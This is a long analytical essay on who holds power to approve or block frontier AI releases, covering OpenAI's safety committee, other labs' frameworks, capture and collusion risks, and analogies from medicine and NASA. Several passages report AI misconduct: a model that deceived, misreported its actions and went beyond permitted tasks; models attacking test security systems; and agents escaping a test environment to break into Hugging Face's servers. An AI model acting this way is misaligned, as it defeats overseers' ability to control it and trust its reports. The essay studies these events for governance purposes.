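The best evidence of how the committee works comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. Many other times, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and waiting for the answer had delayed the release. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

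Kolter's account of the informal delays supports the view that the committee has something like a right of consent. If the company could launch while questions were outstanding, a request for data wouldn't delay the launch. At least for the releases Kolter had in mind, the company appears to have held each model until the committee finished its review.

But the word "requested" suggests that the committee does not hold a key, since a body that does could delay a release by withholding approval. Kolter may have been speaking loosely in court, or the committee may make requests out of courtesy while keeping its formal power. If management always grants those requests, outsiders can't tell whether it has to.

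The significance of two formal delays depends on how many releases the committee reviewed. Two delays in ten major releases would suggest real scrutiny, while two in fifty would be weaker evidence of it. Kolter also doesn't say what happened after each delay. The company might have retrained the model, added a safeguard, or supplied a missing test result and launched a week later. These responses would have protected the public to very different degrees.

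The lack of pushback is encouraging, but the committee's power has not been tested in the hardest case, where the chief executive insists on a date and the committee still refuses. Management may have accepted the delays because the committee was firm enough that arguing seemed pointless, or the committee may have objected only when management was already half persuaded. A refusal that management contested would be better evidence of the committee's position than many refusals that it accepted.

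### Who cleared GPT-6 Astra, and who held back GPT-6.1?

Two decisions OpenAI made in September 2026 should have shown how it divides responsibility. On September 1, it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity but that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Later that month, it shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The Astra decision was unusually hard because the Preparedness Framework had no worked-out safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the company for improvising them instead. Whoever cleared Astra therefore had a few weeks to decide what counted as safe enough and then judge whether the model met that standard.

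The published evidence shows that this took a lot of judgment. In a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% of the attempts still got past the model's own refusals, the only layer of protection counted here. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests simulating the benchmark's own environment, and Astra never did. A sceptical committee member would want to know whether Astra had recognized that it was being tested.

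OpenAI also limited the release. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities at first, and defenders would get access later. Consent to a release can therefore be conditional, and a key holder who doubts the safeguards can agree to a narrower launch. Expanding access later then needs separate consent, because the condition would otherwise have little effect.

In the announcement, the company presents its conclusion as what "we believe" and never names a person or committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate would have made the decision after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee could have halted the release and evidently did not. It may have voted to approve Astra, reviewed the file without objecting, or never taken a position. A consent rule would have required the committee to vote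 for approval, which would have produced a dated record that the company could publish.

The public record on GPT-6.1 Astra has the same gap. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but held it back. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar." CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* and OpenAI's November account of holding models back both attribute the decision to the company as a whole.

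Jain gave the reasons for the decision, but these accounts don't establish who made it. The Safety Advisory Group might have recommended against release and Altman might have agreed, Altman might have decided before the group met, or the committee might have made a third formal request for delay.

The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned launch over safety, but weak evidence that the committee can block one, because a chief executive with sole authority could also cancel a launch. To show that the committee has this power, OpenAI would have to disclose a case in which management wanted to release a model and the committee refused. It could do that without revealing technical secrets, for example by publishing each key holder's decision and its date.

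California, which had earlier negotiated with OpenAI, is now suing it. On November 16, 2026, the state accused the company of endangering the public by testing powerful models without adequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the business as defendants under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. OpenAI can contest the allegations, but the nonprofit, whose committee oversees the company's safety practices, now has its own legal interest in showing what that committee knew and did.

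### Anthropic's two signers

Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to writing two named signers into its policy. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025, staff had to report whether a new model had crossed a capability threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided jointly whether the model had crossed the threshold and whether to deploy it. If they chose to deploy it, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before release, but they did not need either body's approval.

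Neither signer could decide alone, so this is formally a two-key rule. But the Responsible Scaling Officer is an executive. When Anthropic introduced version 2.0 of the policy in October 2024, that was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. Someone that close to the models can notice a flawed test but is poorly placed to represent outsiders, so Anthropic's second signature mainly protected against error.

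A decision from February 2026 shows the limits of that protection. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and acknowledged in the change log on the page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. The interests of the two people reading the test results matter more when the results are less clear, and here both were running the company that wanted to sell the model.

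Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite. The company now publishes roadmaps with detailed safety goals and Risk Reports that estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models. The joint decision does not appear in the company's summary of the rewrite. The rewrite also changed what a signer could insist on, because the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate.

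That freedom is weaker than the old pledge. Under the earlier policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer who wanted to stop a release could point to a rule that also bound the chief executive. Without that rule, the officer has to persuade a superior that stopping is wise, which makes it harder for a second signer to refuse. The company may have had good reasons for the change, since a pledge to pause puts it at a disadvantage if competitors don't pause as well.

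Anthropic has given a larger role to people outside management. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the company's directors. Version 3.2, from April 2026, lets the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and gives it the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers. It also requires regular briefings for the Trust.

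The Trust does not hold a key, because it cannot stop a launch by withholding approval, and its power over board seats works too slowly to affect a single release. But its role in choosing reviewers addresses a weakness that a second signature does not, since both signers may rely on the same misleading report. If management picked every reviewer, it could unintentionally favor firms that share its assumptions. The Trust can reject such a firm and ask for one that would test the model differently.

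The timing of these reviews limits their effect. A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's deployed models, so an outside review of it isn't tied to a particular launch and may arrive after customers have started using a model. Version 3.3, from May 2026, refined how the company updates its risk assessments for individual models between reports. If a review had to be finished before a launch, the Trust's say over reviewers would be much closer to power over the release.

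Having two internal signers also makes it harder for outsiders to learn that someone has broken the rules. Anthropic has reported some of its own lapses, disclosing in October 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It has since widened the channels through which employees can report possible violations and added an informal way to ask about them. These channels could expose a release with a missing signature, but they are less likely to expose a bad decision that both signers properly approved, because there would be no violation to report.

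### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires something closer to consent than to a veto. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company may make it generally available only after an appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate. But the bodies Google has named for this kind of work are internal councils, and a council of employees, like Anthropic's second executive, has difficulty defending outsiders' interests. The people who judge whether a model has reached one of those levels also control whether the council's approval is needed.

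Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives the decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance program, or their delegates. Staff send them a recommendation arguing that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and the officers accept or reject it. At Meta, under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Both procedures separate the people who assess a model from the people who decide, which keeps an enthusiastic research team from clearing its own work. But the people who decide still answer to the chief executive, and nobody outside management has to agree.

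xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is less specific. The company planned to appoint "risk owners," each responsible for reducing a particular risk. Giving a named person that task makes it harder to neglect, but responsibility for reducing a risk doesn't carry the power to stop a release when the reduction falls short.

If the chief executive of one of these companies were determined to release a model, only the board could stop it. However, companies often revise their public frameworks, and a short one may leave out internal checks that work well. A careful leadership team could also make better decisions than a distracted safety committee.

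### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

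The board committee oversees the company's controls and makes sure management corrects failures, but the company can release a model without its approval. If the auditor finds in March that the company's monitoring misses a certain kind of attack, the committee can make management fix the monitoring, but a model released in February will have been exposed in the meantime.

The accord adds little to the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can already halt a release. It could make more difference at a company with no such committee. Directors who have to follow safety controls all year will learn who runs the tests and which results to distrust, and they would already have that knowledge if the board later wanted to give them a key.

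The accord has already had some effect on the evidence. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI described its use of outside assessors in November 2026 partly as a way to meet its commitment to independent assessment. The assessors can see material that outsiders rarely get, including training data, source code and unfinished versions of models. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) twice, once for the model's alignment and once for monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training.

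None of the four has a vote on a release. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings. That makes sense for a group helping to debug a model, but the safety committee needs at least some of this work addressed to it. Transluce's assignment is probably the most useful to a second key holder, because a gap in the company's tests would mislead both the chief executive and the committee. The committee could act on such a finding only if it received the report before the release and OpenAI waited while the committee read it.

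## Capture of one key holder

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but that protects the public only if its members feel free to disagree with management. Capture does not require bribery, because a member who hopes to keep the seat, or who reads only what management sends, may approve one release after another in good faith.

### What a captured key does

The table below adds capture to the earlier example of 100 models, 10 of them unsafe. If the committee approved whatever the chief executive approved, the chief executive would hold the only effective key. The committee could also fail in the opposite way, by refusing releases on behalf of an outsider who wants none.

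| How the committee behaves | Unsafe models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every model for itself | 0.4 | 72.9 |
| Follows the chief executive on one model in four | 0.8 | 74.9 |
| Always follows the chief executive | 2 | 81 |
| Refuses for an outsider on one model in four | 0.3 | 54.7 |
| Always refuses for an outsider | 0 | 0 |

A committee that yields to the chief executive on a quarter of models doubles the number of wrong releases. The damage could be larger, because the chief executive does not need to press the committee on easy cases. If the committee yields only on the few launches where the evidence is bad and a lot of money is at stake, its record on everything else will still look healthy.

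The outsider who wants no release might be a competitor, a customer whose products depend on the current model, or a government that would rather keep the model for its own agencies. Capturing one key lets that outsider block every release. Such a block stops about 182 safe models for every unsafe one that two honest key holders would have approved, so hardly anyone would choose it as a safety measure.

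Requiring two consents makes it easier to block a release by capturing a key holder, because someone who wants to stop it needs to win over only one of the two and can pick the weaker. Forcing a release past two honest key holders requires winning over both. In practice, though, the chief executive usually wants to release already, so only the committee has to be won over.

The chief executive can also come under outside influence. Investors who expect a stock market listing may threaten to replace a chief executive who delays the next model. A government may threaten to cancel a contract unless it gets a model early, and a major customer may ask for months of exclusive use. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose whether its safety committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. This matters even if the contract is harmless, because a committee that knows what the chief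 executive has promised others can judge how much weight to give the chief executive's signature.

### Who chooses the members

A chief executive who influences appointments can fill a committee with people who are unlikely to refuse consent, and never has to tell them how to vote. If the chief executive also influences removals, members who refuse risk losing their seats. If members tend to leave soon after they object, and their replacements come from the chief executive's circle, the committee is probably losing its independence.

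The membership of OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee raised doubts about its independence. When OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, it appointed four directors: Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. It also appointed five of its own technical and policy leaders, so six of the nine members were the chief executive or people who worked for him. Fortune (2024) described the committee as a new safety team that Altman would lead, weeks after he had dismantled the old one. That overstated his role, since Taylor was the chair. The committee was also only advisory, so Altman could not have gained a second key by controlling it.

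In September 2024, when the committee gained its power to delay releases, OpenAI reduced it to four outside directors: Zico Kolter as chair, D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. Altman left the committee, which Engadget interpreted as an attempt to address concerns about conflicts of interest. His departure ended the most direct form of capture, in which the chief executive sits on the committee meant to check him, though he kept his seat on the full board.

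### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI's directors had already learned that opposing a chief executive can lead to directors losing their seats and being criticized publicly. On November 17, 2023, four of the six dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Robison (2023) described how Helen Toner, a researcher and one of the three who left, quickly got an unflattering reputation online for her part in the dismissal.

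The fight may have begun over board appointments. Altman had criticized Toner over an academic paper she co-wrote. Willison (2023) quotes a conjecture by the commentator Gwern that expelling her would have given Altman a temporary majority, which could have appointed enough friendly directors to become permanent. Without Toner, three of the five remaining directors would have been OpenAI executives. But one of them, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, voted to dismiss Altman, so Altman could not have relied on that majority.

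The board had the formal power to remove Altman, but the people it depended on undid its decision. Many employees had a financial stake in the outcome because they expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Still, capture is only one explanation. The directors gave the public almost no reasons, and many employees may sincerely have thought the decision was wrong. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

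Refusing one release is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and few engineers would resign over a month's delay to a launch. But a contested refusal could grow into a fight over the chief executive's job if the chief executive treated it as a vote of no confidence. Committee members who remember the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 would have reason to think about who would back them.

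### Two boards with mostly the same people

The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki of OpenAI's 2025 account of its structure. But the two boards have almost the same members, so most of the Foundation's directors are reviewing their own decisions when they oversee the company.

In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, Altman and seven others whom OpenAI called independent. All but Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's agreement with California therefore required it to add, within a year, at least one more director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but both joined the two boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The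 nonprofit-only seat was still empty when Not For Private Gain checked in early September.

OpenAI appears to have met the late-October deadline. On September 9 it announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, who researches how to align AI with human interests. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined both boards, which would have left the requirement unmet. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he has a seat on its board and on the safety committee but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation's account should carry more weight because the Foundation made the appointment.

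The two boards still overlap heavily. If no one else has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If the four committee members of 2024 are all still serving, three of the committee's five members sit on the company's board too, and the other two, Kolter and Christiano, could not win a vote of the full committee on their own.

OpenAI can fairly reply that members of either board must consider only the mission in safety decisions. Directors who serve on both must also complete annual training on their duties to each. But the rule is little help to a director who approved a launch's budget in March, as a member of the company's board, and finds it awkward to block that launch in June.

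### What management lets the committee see

A chief executive who controls what a committee learns can capture it, even if its members are independent in every other way. Toner gave five examples of how Altman had made the old board's job harder, and *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* examines each of them. In the best-known example, she said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Hetzner (2024) used this claim in the headline of *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

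Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, answered some of this in *The Economist* in 2024. They pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. On that view, management had no major release to report. The dispute shows why it matters who decides whether a release is important enough to mention.

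ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* also quotes Toner as saying that two executives told the board about problems with Altman that they "hadn't felt comfortable sharing before." If she is right, the directors had depended on staff being willing to take a personal risk. The present committee has a better arrangement on paper, because in 2024 OpenAI promised it briefings from company leadership on major releases and regular contact with the safety and security teams. That contact gives the committee a source of information independent of leadership only if employees can speak without their managers in the room.

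A committee that repeatedly hears bad news from the press, a regulator or a lone employee before hearing it from management probably lacks a working channel of its own. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, would be a good case to check. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the platform's servers. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May 12. OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company repaired it and resumed its cyber tests three days later.

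As of September, OpenAI had not said publicly whether anyone told the committee about these warnings before the attack. It gave the committee oversight of the investigation afterwards. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about his view, according to Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. His silence proves little, since a committee chair has ordinary reasons to say nothing during an investigation.

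The attack later became the center of California's lawsuit. In its complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give details of all the incidents. A company spokesperson told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the state (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The allegations concern what OpenAI told a regulator, and it may have told its committee much more. But the committee, like the state, can't ask about an incident it has never heard of.

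The outside assessors who began work at OpenAI in November could help with this, though critics quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* think their access is too narrow. Apollo Research, one of the four groups, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The approved list is the bigger concern for a safety committee, because it lets management know who is talking to the assessors.

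### Staff and money

A safety committee without its own staff has to rely on management's staff to tell it what a test result means and which questions are worth asking, even if its members are willing to refuse a release. An outsider could look for this kind of capture by asking who writes the committee's briefing papers and whether the committee has ever paid for a test that management didn't propose.

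OpenAI's committee consists entirely of part-time board members. The Foundation had hired people for its grant programs, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it employs anyone to help these members oversee the company. As of September, the Foundation had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety."

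Taylor's answer is easy to defend, because he was asked whether the Foundation had its own safety researchers, and an overseer doesn't need to do its own research. The California agreement also lets the committee use company employees, and it could be doing so without outsiders knowing. But borrowed staff wouldn't fix the weakness, because an employee who spends a month looking for flaws in a Safeguards Report and then returns to the team that wrote it has good reason to be lenient.

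### Shares and customers

Financial ties are easier to trace than most other influences because a company can require its key holders to disclose them. It can then compare those ties with how the key holders vote. The company would have reason to question a member who supports every launch before a share sale and becomes more demanding afterwards.

The Foundation itself has the largest stake, a share of the company worth close to $200 billion. A launch that raised the company's value by 1 percent would add about $2 billion to that stake, twice the minimum the Foundation planned to spend in a year. Its directors gain nothing personally from this, but a director who cares about the Foundation's work on disease might come to believe that a profitable release serves the mission. This conflict is harder to notice than simple greed.

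Some directors also run businesses that deal with OpenAI. Two are the chief executives of Nubank and BNY, which are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. These ties are probably modest, because neither bank depends on a particular launch and neither chief executive is known to sit on the safety committee. D'Angelo, who does sit on the committee, runs Quora, whose service Poe sells access to chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI. A new OpenAI model could bring Poe customers or take them away, so an outsider could not guess whether a launch would help or hurt his business. Nothing on the public record suggests that this interest has affected his decisions.

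The California agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the board decide whether an outside business tie disqualifies someone. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board easily passes a test that counts only employment. Under a broader test that also counted customers and investments in the industry, Not For Private Gain argues that a majority of directors would have ties that could affect their judgment.

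The chief executive's own interests need the same attention. Toner said Altman had not told the old board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he described himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI said the ownership was a temporary arrangement to get the fund started quickly, and Altman gave up control in 2024. Even if he stood to gain nothing, the directors could not consider his ownership of the fund without knowing about it.

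### Former colleagues, and Christiano's two jobs

Influence through career hopes and friendship is the hardest to detect. A member may hope for a later job at the company, or may find it unpleasant to stop a launch that old friends have worked on for a year. The best available clue is the movement of people between the two sides. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, now leads the Foundation's work on AI resilience, which OpenAI says will include support for independent testing of models. He is well qualified to choose testers, but some of them may one day criticize people he worked with for years.

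Christiano has a similar tie. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he led alignment research and helped develop a training method that the industry still uses. Because of that work, he is the member most likely to notice a weak alignment test, but he may also know the people who ran it.

Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) is fairly strong evidence that he was not captured when he joined. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He added that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge developers by behavior that outsiders can verify. A few years of working closely with management could soften those views, so the committee's later decisions will be better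 evidence.

An investor might have the opposite worry, that Christiano would be a permanent obstacle to releases. He would be captured if he refused releases because an outside group wanted him to, regardless of what the tests found, but not merely because he has a strong opinion about risk.

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. According to the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself in that job from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This keeps a director of OpenAI's parent from judging OpenAI or its rivals for the government, but it does not limit his work on the safety committee.

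The terms also don't address influence in the opposite direction. If an administration wanted a model released quickly, or kept from the public, an adviser on its payroll could feel pressure to vote accordingly. There is no sign that anyone has tried this. A rule could require committee members to record any contact with a government about a pending release, which would protect Christiano as much as the company.

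### The person who certifies medicines

The European Union gives a second key to someone who usually works for the company. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a medicine manufacturer must have the services of at least one Qualified Person. It may not sell a batch until that person certifies that the batch was made and checked as the law and the medicine's marketing authorization require.

A Qualified Person normally needs a degree in a field such as pharmacy or chemistry and at least two years of practical experience. National authorities enforce the duties of the post and may suspend a Qualified Person while investigating a failure to perform them. A manufacturer that replaces its Qualified Person unexpectedly must inform the authority immediately. French law also requires the equivalent officer, the responsible pharmacist, to tell the medicines agency about any disagreement with management over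 rules that protect public health.

Little of this makes the signer independent of the company. The manufacturer pays the signer's salary, and the directive lets an owner who is qualified fill the post. The law instead makes it riskier to give in to pressure. A Qualified Person may lose a job for refusing to sign, but may lose the right to do that work anywhere for signing falsely. An employer who dismisses someone for refusing also has to explain the vacancy to a regulator.

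The protection guards against pressure but does little else. In July 2018, European authorities recalled blood pressure medicines containing valsartan because a manufacturer's process had been producing a probable carcinogen, apparently since 2012. Qualified Persons had certified the batches for years with no reason to suspect a problem, because the required tests did not cover that impurity.

### NASA's engineers after Columbia

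The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers cancelled the request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had attended important meetings without challenging the managers. The shuttle program also paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it.

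The investigators recommended an independent technical authority with control over safety requirements and every exception to them. They wanted it to be funded directly by NASA headquarters and to have no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA eventually set up a separate chain of command for engineering, safety and medical specialists, funded separately from the programs they oversee. A manager who wants to accept a safety risk needs their formal agreement, and disagreements can go up as far as NASA's Administrator. When a risk threatens lives, the people who will bear it, such as the crew, must also consent.

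In June 2006, two of NASA's protected specialists, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor, declined to recommend launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might again break off the tank. Administrator Michael Griffin launched it anyway. They did not appeal, since the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* returned safely.

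So Scolese and O'Connor did not hold a key at the top level, where one person could still overrule them. But they put their refusal on the record, and it didn't end their careers. O'Connor kept his post for years, and Scolese later served as acting Administrator. OpenAI's directors fared worse in 2023, but they had gone beyond advising their chief executive and tried to remove him.

### Protections a company could copy

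Separate funding would be the easiest safeguard to copy. One percent of the $1 billion that the OpenAI Foundation planned to spend in a year would pay for twenty specialists at $500,000 each, which should be enough staff to check selected evidence without management's help. The committee would have to hire and dismiss them itself, and the Foundation should fix the budget for several years so that nobody could cut it after an unwelcome refusal.

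A company could also adopt the European rule about replacements. If OpenAI had to tell California about each departure from the committee, and let the departing member explain it privately to the state, removing someone for refusing a release would be much riskier. This would cost almost nothing and expose no technical secrets.

The Qualified Person's personal stake would be harder to reproduce. No profession certifies AI models for release, so a committee member has no license to lose. A regulator can also show that a signer was wrong by checking a medicine against its approved specification, but the committee has to judge risks that nobody has defined so exactly. NASA requires the people who bear a risk to consent to it, which is impractical when the risk falls on the general public.

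Secure tenure is the protection most likely to backfire, because a chief executive who can't remove a committee member for refusing honestly will also find it hard to remove one who refuses on a competitor's behalf. Majority voting limits the damage, since one captured member of five can't normally block a release alone. European law suggests handling the remaining risk by letting an outside authority suspend a signer who neglects their duty. An AI company would have to find an authority willing to do this. The California Attorney General, who is currently suing OpenAI, is the most obvious candidate for that company.

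## Collusion between the two key holders

The safety committee colludes with the chief executive when it approves a forbidden release because it expects to gain as well, unlike a captured committee, which serves the chief executive's interest. Secure tenure and a separate budget protect members who want to refuse a release, but they don't help if the members would rather approve it.

### Bargains, favors and shared interests

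The clearest case is an explicit bargain over one release. The chief executive promises to double the committee's research budget, and its members drop their objection to a model that failed a safeguard test. This is collusion even if no member personally receives money. Negotiating over the model itself is different because it can reduce the risk, and both sides can say so publicly. For example, the committee might consent because management has limited the launch to vetted customers.

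Favors exchanged across releases are harder to spot. The committee might approve a doubtful model in March, and the chief executive might accept a two-month delay to another in June. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, so an outsider would have to compare the two to notice the trade. A committee could even build a respectable record of refusals this way by refusing only launches that management didn't mind delaying.

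Key holders can also collude without discussing it. If both own shares, both gain from a launch that raises the price, and each can guess that the other will sign. A shared fear that a more careless company will launch first if they wait has the same effect, though the motive is less selfish. Whether acting on that fear is collusion depends on the standard applied. An OpenAI director bound to consider only the company's mission could sincerely argue that beating a careless rival serves that mission.

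### When splitting authority makes collusion dearer

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, final version 1986), Tirole argued that coalitions inside an organization can greatly reduce both supervision and communication. His argument concerns an owner, a worker, and a supervisor who reports on the worker. If the supervisor finds evidence that would cost the worker 10 if the owner saw it, the worker will pay up to 10 for silence, so the owner has to offer the supervisor at least 10 for the evidence. If the worker can pay only in an awkward form, such as a future consulting job that the supervisor values at half its cost, a reward of 5 is enough. Rules that make side payments awkward therefore lower the reward the owner has to offer, even when people can get around them.

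In an AI company, the chief executive corresponds to the worker, the committee to the supervisor, and the public, which has the most to lose from a wrong release, to the owner. But the public doesn't set anyone's pay, so it can't outbid the chief executive.

The supervisor can also agree not to investigate. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this kind of agreement to Tirole's model and found that the owner can ignore the possibility of such agreements if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Safety testing is often slow and expensive, so the committee would have a ready excuse for not ordering another test, and the file would contain no false statement that could later expose the agreement.

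Splitting the supervisor's job can make collusion more expensive. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that dividing tasks and information sources among several regulators can protect against capture and improve social welfare. Laffont and Martimort derived this benefit for corrupt offers that the regulated company would accept regardless of its characteristics.

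Suppose a company gains 12 by hiding two defects and loses the whole gain if either becomes known. A regulator who knows about both can sell silence for up to 12. If two regulators each know about one defect, and the company thinks there is an even chance that the other will report, one regulator's silence is worth only 6 to the company. A reward slightly above 6 is then enough to make that regulator report. But if the two regulators share what they know and bargain together, they can again sell their silence for up to 12.

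A two-key rule doesn't create this kind of separation by itself, because the chief executive wants the release and the committee is the only regulator. To get the benefit, the company would have to give another body its own evidence and someone else to report to.

### Bribing one official or two

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested whether a second official makes bribery less common. In Munich, 192 participants played ten rounds of a bribery game whose instructions did not mention corruption. A client could offer an official up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could keep the money and do nothing, or spend 4 units on a favor worth 16 to the client. The favor took 24 units from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

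Some clients faced one official, while others faced two who both had to agree. If the two chose differently, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. After that, one refusal stopped the deal.

Lone officials completed corrupt deals 25% of the time, while pairs did so over 40% of the time. If the officials in each pair had decided independently, each agreeing as often as a lone official, the rate for pairs would have been about 6%.

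| Officials | Corrupt deals completed | Both agreed from the start | One gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | – | – |
| Two, each receiving the full bribe | 47% | 24% | 23% |
| Two, sharing the bribe | 42% | 22% | 20% |

In 144 cases, the two officials initially disagreed about whether to deliver the favor, and in 86 of those the one who had refused gave way. If every initial refusal had stood, pairs would have completed corrupt deals about as often as lone officials did, although later rounds might have gone differently.

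The messages may explain why so many gave in. More than half were arguments for earning more over the ten rounds, and only about one in eight mentioned the harm to others. When someone did raise that harm, an argument for profit followed in the same conversation more than three-quarters of the time, and 82% of those cases ended in a corrupt deal. Pairs also bargained better than lone officials because they tended to turn down small bribes and reward large ones.

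Other experiments have had mixed results on whether a second person reduces corruption. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) found more corruption in groups than among individuals, both in paying bribes and in taking them. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) required two people to agree before paying a bribe. The requirement made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

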